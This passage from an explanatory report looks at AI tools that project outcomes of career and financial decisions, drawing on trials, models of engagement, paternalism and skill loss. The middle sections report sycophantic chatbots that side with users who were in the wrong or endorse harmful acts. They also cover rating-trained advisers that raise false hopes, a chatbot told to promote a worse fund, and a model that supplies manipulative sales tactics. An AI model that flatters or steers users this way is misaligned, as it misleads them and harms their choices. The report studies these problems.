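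Choukhmane told Vereckey that some differences in advice are reasonable, since men and women differ in life expectancy and income risk. If so, the tool should show any such assumption so that a user with an unusually secure job can correct it.

### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial, run in 2023, with 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses such as food stalls, poultry farms and computer shops. Their median age was 26. Half got an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp as often as they liked and which answered each question with three to five suggestions. The others got a standard business guide. The researchers surveyed profits and revenue four times in roughly the two months after the first group got the assistant.

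On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. But owners whose businesses had been performing below the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the assistant than without it, while those above the median may have gained about 15%. The evidence for the loss is stronger, because the uncertainty range for the gain included zero. The difference between the two groups was also statistically significant, and the researchers had planned this test before they saw the data.

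The 2024 draft of the study suggested that the results were uneven because struggling owners had asked about harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, concludes that struggling and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar answers, but acted on different parts of them. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions, according to HBS AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most*. Struggling owners more often picked generic ones, such as cutting prices or buying advertising. By contrast, one stronger owner rented out gaming accessories in a cybercafe, and another sold cold drinks to people waiting at a car wash, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

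The researchers attribute this to judgement. That explanation is plausible but less certain than the loss itself, because nobody randomly assigned the owners to different suggestions. A struggling owner may have cut prices because they couldn't afford gaming accessories.

Unlike in the financial simulation, experience with AI didn't seem to matter. About 36% of the Kenyan owners already used ChatGPT every week, and Otis and colleagues found no significant difference between them and the other owners, or between men and women. The trial was too small to exclude modest differences, but it suggests that practice with chatbots doesn't replace knowing which suggestion fits the business.

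Current models are far more capable than the early Kenyan assistant and would probably give fewer generic suggestions, especially if they could see the business's accounts. But users would still have to choose among suggestions, and an average result near zero could again hide people who were losing money. Anyone testing a projection tool should therefore report results separately for users who were struggling at the start, and define those groups in advance.

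### Showing the consequences with the advice

A projection might have stopped some of the price cuts. If a shop sells 100 items a week at 100 shillings each, and each costs the owner 70, the weekly profit is 3,000 shillings. Cutting the price to 90 reduces the profit on each item from 30 to 20, so the shop has to sell 150 items to make the same money. "Consider lowering your prices" sounds harmless, but an owner who is told that the cut would require 50% more customers might ask where they would come from. To work this out, the tool could ask the owner for the current price and the cost of each item.

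Asking everyone the same questions could also narrow the gaps in financial advice, because the advice would depend less on how well a person writes a message. The structured message in the simulation improved the advice this way, but it left out everything respondents had said they wanted, including the 26-year-old's wish to go out more. A tool would have to collect the figures by form and let people describe their aims in their own words. Nobody has yet tested whether that would help weaker users catch up.

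*Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects* reports the closest thing to a successful trial of projections in this area, a field experiment that did not use a chatbot. People looking for work in occupations with few vacancies received a message that suggested suitable alternative occupations and compared the prospects in each with those in the occupation they had been pursuing. Most opened the message. Among unemployed people in labour markets with long-standing shortages of jobs, employment, working hours and income were all 5–6% higher after 18 months.

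That message combined a recommendation with a projection, so the trial can't show which helped. The message had several advantages over an open-ended chatbot. The researchers sent it to people who were likely to be looking in the wrong place, without waiting for them to ask a question, and it gave them a few specific alternatives. The warehouse worker might get more from a short message like this than from a long conversation about whether to become a nurse.

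A trial registered in August 2026 should help to separate the effects of informing people from those of pushing them to act. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya*, Baier (2026) plans to compare guidance from an AI, a human counsellor and both together. Six to nine months later, the study will measure employment, earnings and how well each person's job matches the preferences they stated before the guidance. The last measure is unusual and useful because it would count a lower-paid job with free evenings as a success for someone who had asked for free evenings. The first results are unlikely before 2027.

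## What the tool is built and paid to do

The Kenyan trial will measure after six to nine months whether people found work that suits them. A company that changes its product every week can't wait that long, so it relies on numbers it can collect the same day, such as minutes of use, return visits and ratings. What a projection tool shows people depends heavily on which of these numbers its developer tries to raise, and the developer's choice depends partly on who pays the developer.

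### From revenue to the screen

If advertising funds a projection tool, as it does a social media feed, the incentive to keep users engaged could affect, in three steps, what the warehouse worker sees on the screen.

1. Managers want more income, so they give the product team a target of more minutes per user.
2. The team shows two versions of the tool to randomly chosen users and keeps whichever version holds them longer.
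3. After hundreds of such tests, the tool ends every projection with a hint about another possible future, and sends the worker an alert whenever the outlook for nurses changes by 1%.

A version that settled the question in ten minutes would have been rejected in favor of one that took forty, so the worker would get a tool that is good at keeping decisions open. Nobody in this example sets out to mislead anyone, and every figure on the screen could be accurate.

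### Why more use need not mean more benefit

A company that cared only about its users could make the same mistake if it judged their interests by their behaviour. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform that tries to make people happy but can see only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

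In the model, a person looks at one item after another and has two sets of preferences, considered and impulsive. Four quantities matter:

- v is the average value of an item to the person's considered preferences, while they are still interested.
- W is the value of what they would otherwise do with the time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that they still have a considered reason to go on.
- p is the chance that an item sets off an impulse to see one more, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

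Considered interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of those items brings a net gain of v − W. Impulse then holds the person for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs them W. So on average:

Items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table sets W at 1.

| Content | v | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
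| Interesting for longer | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| More moreish and more valuable | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Much more moreish | 2 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |

Each of three changes lengthens the visit from four items to five. One leaves the person worse off, and a company that only counted items couldn't tell which. If the company keeps raising p alone, visits get longer until p reaches 0.8, when the person gains nothing by coming. Above 0.8, they stop coming. This may be why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

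Changing the company's motives would not solve the problem. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, a browser plug-in that reordered someone's feed for their own good would make the same errors if it relied only on their past behaviour. It would need other evidence, such as survey answers.

The model describes media feeds, where each item has some value in itself, so longer visits bring more benefit when p is 0. Even then, the link between visit length and benefit is weak for a projection tool, because most of the benefit comes after the person closes the tool.

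### When the target is approval

A developer could ignore how long people use a tool and ask them whether its answers were good. Chatbot developers already do something like this through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the chatbot is trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Even without advertising, this method can encourage sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

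Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They gave 11 language models thousands of descriptions of things people had done or planned to do. These included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, chosen because readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of these posts. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The 47% counts only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which were typically about a fifth of the total.

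The study's headline figure is that AI affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be a gap in percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, so the rates may differ for current models.

In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people in the United States recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had left someone out, and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Both chatbots were versions of GPT-4o. As Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper, the researchers instructed one to treat the person's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. Compared with people who talked to the critical chatbot, those who talked to the agreeable one:

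- felt more in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale (25%)
- were less willing to apologise or put things right, by 0.49 points (10%)
- rated the answers 9% higher
- gave a 13% higher rating for how likely they were to use the chatbot again.

The other two experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from Reddit, had similar results. Telling people that a reply came from an AI system rather than a person did not significantly change how much it swayed them. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that people found the agreeable and critical chatbots equally objective.

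The study had no neutral chatbot, so its results compare people who were told they were right with people who were told they were wrong. Some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves unfairly, especially in the live conversations, where no independent judge had decided who was at fault. This doesn't affect the finding that matters most for projection tools, which is that people preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. A developer who trained on their ratings would therefore get more agreement, whether or not it was deserved.

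A sycophantic projection tool could please people by confirming their views without inventing any figures. It could learn to show people who sound excited about nursing the 6,000 gain for qualified nurses, and show people who sound reluctant the 3,300 average for everyone who starts the course.

### Judging advice after its consequences

The obvious remedy is to train the tool on people's later judgments instead of their first impressions. Forethought suggests asking people to rate what they read a few days later, but doubts that they can always tell in retrospect what was useful. It also foresees that a developer would need plenty of data on long-term preferences to build a good tool, but would need a good tool to attract the people who supply that data. For a career choice, the developer would also have to wait years for each rating.

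*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the consequences of a choice instead of waiting for them. Its main test was a chatbot that advises shoppers. For example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the full specifications. Training on hindsight takes five steps.

1. The chatbot answers the customer's questions about three products.
2. A larger language model, playing the customer, buys one of them or nothing.
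3. The larger model simulates what happens next, which here means finding out whether the product meets the customer's requirement.
4. Now knowing how things turned out, the larger model compares two such episodes and picks the one with the better service.
5. Training pushes the chatbot towards the behaviour that won.

Ordinary training leaves out the third step, so the rater has to guess how the purchase will turn out. The chatbot's own claims influence that guess, so raising false hopes earns a good rating. With hindsight, the rater judges the simulated outcome, which a false claim about the television's resolution does not improve.

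Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by how well it served the customer. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one. When they trained Llama 2, a small model from Meta, on immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average purchase score fell to −0.71. When they trained it on hindsight ratings instead, satisfaction was 0.41 and the average purchase score was 0.18.

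They then had 200 people shop with the help of a newer small model trained in one of the two ways.

| Trained on | Rating straight away (1–5) | Rating after learning the result | Purchase score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The regret rate comes from buyers' decisions to keep or return the product. People's immediate ratings were almost the same, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to choose the better chatbot.

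The same reversal could happen with career advice. Suppose 100 people in the warehouse worker's position read an upbeat answer, which gives only the pay of qualified nurses, and another 100 read a full answer, which adds the dropout rate and the night shifts. The full answer discourages some people from starting the training, but those who do start are more likely to finish. The figures are invented, and the average ratings, out of 5, are in brackets.

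| | Upbeat answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating straight away | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| People who train and qualify | 48 (4.5) | 40 (4.5) |
| People who train and drop out | 32 (1.5) | 10 (3.0) |
| People who stay at the warehouse | 20 (3.5) | 50 (4.0) |
| Average rating in hindsight | 3.3 | 4.1 |

Training on first impressions would favour the upbeat answer, whereas training on hindsight would favour the full one. But if the developer used a simulator that wrongly had everyone who starts the course finish it, the upbeat answer would score 4.30 in hindsight and the full answer 4.25, so training on hindsight would also favour the upbeat answer.

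Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by replacing the larger model with the chatbot's own small one. The purchase score dropped from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings. So the simulator doesn't have to be very good, at least when its job is to check a fact in a product table, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. But a projection tool is itself trying to predict outcomes such as whether a warehouse worker would finish a nursing course and enjoy the job, so a developer who trained it on simulated careers would be checking its guesses against the simulator's guesses.

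Long-term choices also need long simulations. Liang and colleagues prove that a rater who sees far enough ahead will judge almost as well as one who sees everything. Under their assumptions, stopping after period N can cause an error of up to γᴺ⁺¹ of the most that could be at stake, where γ is the constant discount factor per period. If γ is 0.95 a year, a simulation that stops after year five could be off by up to 74% of that amount, and one that stops after year thirty by up to 20%.

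Even in real hindsight, people may not know what they missed. In the shopping experiment, people who bought nothing learned no more about the products, so they couldn't regret missing a good one. Some of the 50 people who stayed at the warehouse because of the full answer might have loved nursing, but they would still rate the answer highly because they would never find out. A tool trained on such ratings could become too discouraging. Bad luck can also make good advice look bad, though this matters less when a developer averages ratings over many users.

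### Sponsors and advertisements

A developer may also have a financial interest in which option people choose. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment from the University of Bayreuth in Germany that tested what a chatbot can do for a sponsor. People decided how much of a regular income of 100 units to invest, then chose between two funds that followed the same imaginary index. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%.

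Someone investing 50 units would keep (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 units in the first fund and (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7 in the second, before any change in the index. For someone investing 100, the figures are 89.2 and 91.2. So for any given amount, one fund was better however the index moved, but investors had to do some arithmetic to see which.

The adviser was GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model that picked the better fund 99% of the time when the researchers asked it neutrally. In the experiment, they instructed it to promote a randomly chosen fund. Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. The table shows how many did so with advice.

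| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant, paid commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

The chatbot was more persuasive than the human advisers in both directions. The gap was smaller, but still present, in a smaller test with people who worked as financial advisers. Knowing about the bank's interest made no detectable difference. People in that group knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which fund they chose, but they didn't know which choice would trigger it, so they couldn't tell which way to correct for it.

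Participants also had little reason to check the chatbot's claims, because the worse fund cost someone who invested everything only about six pence on average. People choosing a real pension might be more careful, but many would find the fees just as hard to compare. Greubel and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which persuasive chatbots led more people to choose sponsored products, and telling people about the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

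General chatbots now make money from advertising. OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By the end of August, the ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion and helping to pay for the free version (OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026)). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the total at 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers, and ChatGPT's weekly users at over 1.2 billion.

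These ads differ from the Bayreuth chatbot in that, according to OpenAI, they appear separately from the answers and do not influence them (Mathrubhumi, *Ads in ChatGPT reach 26 more countries; company says they will not influence answers*, 2026). The conversation does influence the ads, however. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model works out what the user wants over several turns and runs the auction for the ad space. A worker who asked ChatGPT about nursing could therefore see an accurate answer beside an ad for an expensive private college.

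If the separation holds, an advertiser can't buy a sentence in the answer, which removes the most direct danger. The company still earns more if people bring it decisions that end in a purchase. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announces better tools for showing advertisers what their ads achieve. If the people who train the model also started working towards those results, the answers could gradually come to favour buying without any advertiser asking for it, and outsiders would struggle to detect the change.

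### Leanings that nobody paid for

A model can favour certain options even if its maker gains nothing from them. The simulated financial adviser that told people to save too much had no sponsor. Greubel and colleagues cite studies in which language models built portfolios with familiar investment biases, or relied heavily on a client's risk tolerance and largely ignored other relevant factors. Recommendations also varied between models.

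A model's leanings may come from the training text, the people who rated its answers, or rules the developer wrote. A careers adviser who favours safe jobs affects a few hundred people, but a popular model with the same leaning could affect millions. Asking a second model is a useful check, but models trained on similar text may agree because they share a leaning.

A tool's leaning is sometimes hard to separate from its maker's interests. For example, any projection of pay in 2045 includes a guess about AI progress, and an AI company has a stake in what people believe about that progress.

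### What different remedies would fix

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | The company can do without advertisers and sponsors | It still wants renewals, and some people can't pay |
| Public provision | The tool needs neither advertisers nor renewals, and can be free | The government may prefer some choices to others |
| Legal duty of loyalty | The company must put users' interests before its own | Honest mistakes, and disloyalty that nobody can prove |
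| Disclosure | Users, journalists and rivals can see who pays | Users may follow the advice anyway |
| Outside audits | Inaccurate or slanted projections come to light | Long-term results take years, and nobody sees the option not taken |

A subscription weakens the incentive to maximise engagement but doesn't remove it. The company no longer profits from each extra minute of use, but it still needs people to come back, and in the sycophancy study people were more willing to return to the chatbot that agreed with them. A fee for each decision would suit a projection tool better, because the company could then afford for a satisfied customer to stay away for five years. Employers could pay instead, but the warehouse operator might not want its staff to see how much better off they would be as nurses.

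A public tool could have the opposite slant. A government short of nurses has a reason to show the 6,000 and omit the people who drop out. Giving responsibility for the tool to a body that doesn't also recruit nurses would help.

A duty of loyalty would make some of this illegal. Investment advisers in the United States already owe one to their clients, and a similar law for projection tools could prohibit a company from ranking options by how much it earns from them. The law would be less effective against sycophancy, because a company could sincerely argue that it was giving users what they rated most highly. Courts would need a standard for users' interests that went beyond their immediate approval.

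Disclosure did little in the Bayreuth experiment, but a more specific notice might work better. "The bank earns more if you choose the second fund" shows people which way to correct, especially if the cost of both funds appears beside it in pounds. Researchers could test such a notice cheaply.

Audits are the only remedy in the table that checks the projections themselves. The quickest method is to enter the same case twice with one detail changed. An auditor could describe the warehouse worker as hoping to become a nurse, then as hoping to stay in the job, or run the case with and without a sponsor. The odds of qualifying and the projected pay should stay the same. These paired tests would catch sycophancy and many effects of sponsorship, but not a bias that affects both versions equally. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require audits of models' behaviour before release, using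 measures like theirs.

To find such biases, auditors have to compare projections with what happened. Suppose a tool gave 1,000 users an 80% chance of finishing a course at a college that sponsors it, and 650 finished. It gave another 1,000 users a 70% chance at other colleges, and 700 finished. Across all 2,000 users, the tool predicted that 75% would finish and 67.5% did, which looks like mild optimism. But the projections matched the result at the other colleges and were 15 points too high at the sponsor's. With only 50 users at the sponsor's college, chance alone would typically shift the result by about 7 points, so an auditor could easily miss a smaller bias.

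Such an audit could start with outcomes that arrive within a year or two, such as whether people finished their first year. Showing that users were better off with the tool would still take a trial. The auditor would also need a copy of every projection from the day the user saw it, including those for options the user turned down, because a company that keeps the only records can choose later which ones to hand over.

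## Paternalism and the user's own judgement

A tool could pass every audit and still be bad for its users. It might do so much of their thinking that they get worse at it. It might also be paternalistic, meaning that it pushes them towards a choice for their own good when they haven't asked for help, even if the choice is a good one.

### From answering a question to blocking an action

The table lists six things a tool could do, roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

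| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer a request | The warehouse worker asks what nursing training would lead to, and the tool shows the odds |
| Add a projection | The worker asks only what nurses earn, and the tool adds that 3 in 10 students drop out |
| Order the options | The tool puts nursing at the top of the list |
| Warn | "You may regret this" appears as the worker writes a resignation letter |
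| Delay | The tool holds the letter until the next morning |
| Block | The tool refuses to send the letter |

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin sets three conditions for a paternalistic act: it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, is done without their consent, and is done only for their own good. Blocking the letter meets all three, and so does delaying it if the worker never agreed to that. A warning doesn't, because in Dworkin's view even the label on a cigarette packet doesn't interfere with smokers' liberty or autonomy.

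Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler use the word much more broadly. Bet On It's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 5* quotes a critical book that collects their examples, including giving someone accurate directions to the subway. By that standard, all six steps could be paternalistic. Dworkin objects that, under a definition this broad, "benevolence" could replace "paternalism" with no important loss. Calling a step paternalistic settles very little, so it is more useful to ask what might be wrong with each one.

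Offering facts is usually respectful, but Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of their judgement, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is theirs to decide. A tool that shows the dropout rate to everyone who asks about nursing conveys no distrust of this worker, but it would if it showed the rate only to people in low-paid jobs.

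*Identity Threat* describes an imaginary case in which Tina, who knows more about education than Ursula, steers Ursula's choice of where to study. Ursula can agree that Tina is better informed and still resent being steered, because knowing more doesn't entitle Tina to guide the choice. Similarly, becoming more accurate doesn't entitle a tool to guide its user's choices.

The six steps rank intrusion imperfectly, because the worker can see a warning and dismiss it in a second but may never notice that the order of a list is steering them. Dworkin suggests that a nudge limits autonomy if people would reject its influence once they learned of it, so that it stopped working. A developer could test this by telling half of users why the options are in that order. If their choices change, the ordering was working only because people didn't know about it. A default in a study of end-of-life care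 that Dworkin cites passed this kind of test, remaining as effective after people learned the reason for it.

### Asking for help in advance

If the worker sets the tool to hold any resignation letter written after midnight, the same delay no longer meets Dworkin's second condition, because the worker consented to it. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), a reply to Tsai, supports a similar conclusion. It holds that unwanted persuasion is wrong because it goes against a person's will, and someone who has asked for a warning wants to receive it. The guardian angel that Forethought sketches would need this kind of permission, since it watches people's messages without waiting for a question.

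Consent to one kind of warning does not cover every other kind. Someone who turned on warnings about fraud has not agreed to warnings about leaving their job. If the tool came switched on with a new phone, or an employer installed it, the user may not have agreed to anything. A tool should therefore request consent separately for each type of decision and for how far it may intervene.

The problem is harder when people change their minds. In January, the worker might sign up for a course that starts in September and ask the tool to impose a one-week delay on withdrawing. In September, because of present bias, the worker wants to quit at once and objects to the delay.

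Sunstein would add up the well-being of both selves, which favours staying on the course. Dworkin describes another justification, based on what people would agree to if they knew their own weaknesses. For example, people who know they discount the future might accept a seat-belt law. This reasoning supports the January self, who foresaw the temptation and asked for help with it.

But by September the worker may know something they didn't know in January. A child may have fallen ill, or they may have found after a week on the ward that they can't bear the job. A tool that always enforced the earlier choice would hold people to plans that no longer make sense. The tool should limit the delay to the week the worker chose, and lift it at once if the worker gives a reason they hadn't foreseen in January. A user could invent a reason, but having to write it down would still slow an impulse.

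### Sunstein's case for choice engines

Sunstein has developed his argument for choice engines over three papers. *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) gives a short version, *Brave New World?* (final version 2025) expands it, and *Liberal AI* (February 2026) connects it to the liberal tradition. The argument starts from internalities, the costs that people impose on their future selves, which here result from missing information and bias.

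The usual remedies, such as warning labels, treat everyone alike and often affect the wrong people. Sunstein cites research in which graphic warning labels on sugary drinks led people without self-control problems to cut down, while people with those problems responded much less. The average person would have paid about $1 not to see the labels. An AI system could identify people who lack a particular fact or have a particular bias, and leave everyone else alone. Calboli and Engelen also argue that personalised nudges could fit people's own aims better, though they doubt that governments can simply copy what has worked for companies.

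People would also stay free to choose something else. Sunstein describes a range of engines, from ones that list suitable options to ones that forbid the rest. Moderately paternalistic engines fall in between, adding "are you sure?" questions or extra clicks.

The liberal case for free choice, which Sunstein traces to John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, rests largely on the argument that people should choose for themselves because they know their own circumstances best. In *Hayekian behavioral economics* (2021), Sunstein had already presented research on bias as a challenge to that argument. *Liberal AI* holds that an engine can correct people's mistakes and still respect their autonomy and dignity.

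Sunstein concedes that an engine might rely on crude facts such as age and income, share human biases, or have biases that nobody has named yet. Its designers might also be badly informed or want people's money. When he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling expensive cars, it supplied ten techniques, including a decoy model to make the target car look like good value. He wants legal safeguards against deception and manipulation, and writes that illiberal AI already exists.

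Another difficulty with the argument from internalities is that if harm to later selves justifies steering people, enough of it could justify forcing them. Sunstein accepts this and treats freedom of choice as a presumption that strong evidence can overcome. He finds it at least plausible that American fuel economy standards, which limit what carmakers can sell, are justified partly because they protect drivers from their own mistakes. The Obama administration projected $633 billion in benefits from such standards, including $529 billion in savings for drivers.

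One of Sunstein's main reasons for preserving free choice is that people want different things. That reason gets weaker as an engine gets better at identifying what each person wants. If an engine is very good at this, he has to defend free choice on grounds of autonomy and dignity, and his critics think that part of his argument is weak.

### McCord's reply

Brendan McCord's Cosmos Institute essay *Brave New Nudge* argues that Sunstein has used only half of Mill's argument. Mill also thought that people develop judgement by choosing, as muscles develop through use. Someone who accepts an engine's advice on a car may get a better car, but gets no practice in weighing trade-offs. The essay calls success the engine's greatest danger. Over ten years of such decisions, McCord expects a ratchet effect. It makes more sense to defer to the engine the more often it is right, and people's own judgement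 falls further behind as they defer.

McCord also attacks the engine's standard. Sunstein wants it to steer people towards what they would choose if they had enough information and no biases. In practice, the engine or its designers will have to define this idealised chooser. Users may think they are discovering what they really want when they are adopting the engine's version of it.

The worker who refuses to spend 100 now for a benefit of 130 next year shows why this objection has force. The refusal counts as a mistake if the engine uses a β of 1, on the assumption that people should have no present bias, but as sensible if it uses 0.7 as the worker's considered view of how much the future matters. The refusal is consistent with both assumptions. There would be better evidence of a mistake if the worker had planned to accept, backed out on the day and regretted it later. Even then, someone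 has to judge whether the plan or the refusal reflects what the worker wants.

Correcting an error of fact, though, doesn't require an idealised chooser. A worker who believes the benefit is 110 when it is 130 is wrong by any standard. A projection tool can correct this and let the user decide how much weight to give the future. Somebody must still judge which outcomes to show. Mills (2022), in *The autonomous choice architect*, argues that responsibility for such automated influence remains with the people who program it.

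McCord's argument about practice is also weaker against a tool that only informs. Many people take the job a cousin mentions, or do what their parents did, and Mill wrote that someone who acts from custom "makes no choice". Comparing four jobs on pay, evenings and interest takes more judgement than either. McCord's own Cosmos Institute allows for such tools in *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* The piece contrasts early flight instruments, which extended the pilot's senses, with the autopilot, which left the pilot to supervise. But a user can still hand the decision to a tool meant to inform by typing "just tell me which one".

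How much harm the ratchet does depends on whether the tool stays good. Suppose someone picks the better option 70% of the time alone and the tool picks it 85% of the time. A user who catches a third of the tool's mistakes, without overruling it when it is right, reaches 90%. If ten years of deferring leaves them unable to catch any, they drop to 85%, which is still better than they did alone. But if a new owner then tilts the tool towards sponsors and its accuracy falls to 60%, a user who still catches a third of its mistakes would manage 73%, while one who has stopped checking would get 60%. McCord also points out that a manipulative engine exploits the habit of trust that users form with a good one.

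*Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy* argues that patients do not lose their autonomy merely by depending on doctors. Their autonomy is at risk when they overrate the doctors' expertise or find it hard in practice to go against advice. To avoid both problems, a tool's developers would need to publish how often its projections have been right and make the option it rates lowest as easy to choose as any other.

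McCord thinks that someone who was right 85% of the time for life by deferring to AI would still have lost the ability to govern themselves. No experiment can settle this claim, because it is about what makes a life good, but experiments can test whether help from AI weakens people's skills.

### What experiments show about loss of skill

The best-known evidence comes from school mathematics. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) describes a field experiment with about 1,000 high-school students. Some practised with GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4. Others used GPT Tutor, which was designed to teach and gave hints instead of answers. A control group practised without AI. All the students then took an exam without AI. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports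 the results relative to the control group.

| | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

If the control group had averaged 60 marks in the exam, a 17% drop would mean an average of about 50. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, the researchers think the GPT Base students relied on the chatbot to solve the problems and so didn't learn the underlying ideas well enough. Good design removed the harm but produced no detectable gain in the exam, even though practice scores were more than twice as high as the control group's. A developer who judged either version by its practice scores would have badly overestimated how much students were learning.

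Two papers from 2026 reached similar conclusions. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* found that programmers who learned an unfamiliar code library with an AI assistant understood it less well afterwards, although those who kept thinking while using the assistant preserved their learning. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* found that people who had used AI did worse without it and gave up more readily. McCord also cites an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. This suggests that people can misjudge how AI affects their own work, though the experiment measured speed rather than loss of skill.

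Life decisions are like schoolwork in that someone who reads a finished answer gets less practice than someone who works it out. But the differences are large. Students do exercises only to learn, whereas a worker choosing a career mainly needs to choose well. Mathematics exercises have correct answers, and students quickly find out whether they were right. A person might choose a career three times and wait years to learn how each choice turned out, so deciding alone may not teach them much either. People can also still use the tool on the day they decide, whereas teachers take it away for an exam.

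A closer test would give one group a projection tool for a year of real decisions while a control group decided alone. Both groups would then make a new decision without the tool, and researchers could check whether they asked about people who drop out, or noticed that an advert compared graduates with everyone else. The school results are a good reason to design tools that keep users thinking, but without such a trial they are a poor guide to how much judgement people would lose.

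### Steering people to conventional choices

Sandra Matz, a professor at Columbia Business School, worries that AI will make people more alike. In CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why* (2026), she says that language models predict the most likely next word, and "by definition, that's average."

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, tested this in two studies. The first used old data from 1,000 American Facebook users. GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that a user already followed. On average, its choices were more popular than random picks from the same pairs. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation for a generic agent, and less than half that for a personalised agent, which had a description of the user. But the personalised agent's choices covered a narrower range of topics.

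In the second study, 348 people picked films, books and podcasts from lists of 150. A generic agent's picks were much more popular than people's own, but also more varied. A personalised agent's picks were less popular than people's own, and less varied by one of two measures. So Matz's remark about averages holds for a model that knows nothing about the user. When the model has a description of the user, the most likely choice is the one most typical of that person, which can keep them close to what they already like.

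Both studies tested agents that choose for people rather than tools that advise them. In the second, ChatGPT also sorted the lists before people browsed them, which is closer to advice. Compared with a random order, this hardly changed how popular or varied people's choices were. The result is reassuring about ordering, but it may not apply to decisions such as careers, because people may not browse 150 careers the way they browse 150 films for pleasure.

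Users can also drift towards conventional options because explaining what they want is tiring. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) models people who can either accept an AI's default output or explain what they want. In a simplified version, explaining takes 10 points of effort, and a person who accepts the default loses 1 point for each point by which their tastes differ from it. Someone who differs by 2 accepts the default and loses little. Someone who differs by 9 also accepts it, and ends up further from what they wanted than someone who differs by 30, who explains. Such a tool therefore changes slightly unusual people the most.

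A projection tool can also favour common paths because it has more data on them. With records of 10,000 nurses and 40 piano tuners, it can estimate average pay much more precisely for nurses. If it shows only how uncertain each estimate is, a cautious worker may reject piano tuning because few people have tried it, even if it is no riskier. The tool should show when a range is wide because data is scarce. It could also ask a few specific questions, so that users don't have to work out for themselves what makes them different.

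### The illusion of opting

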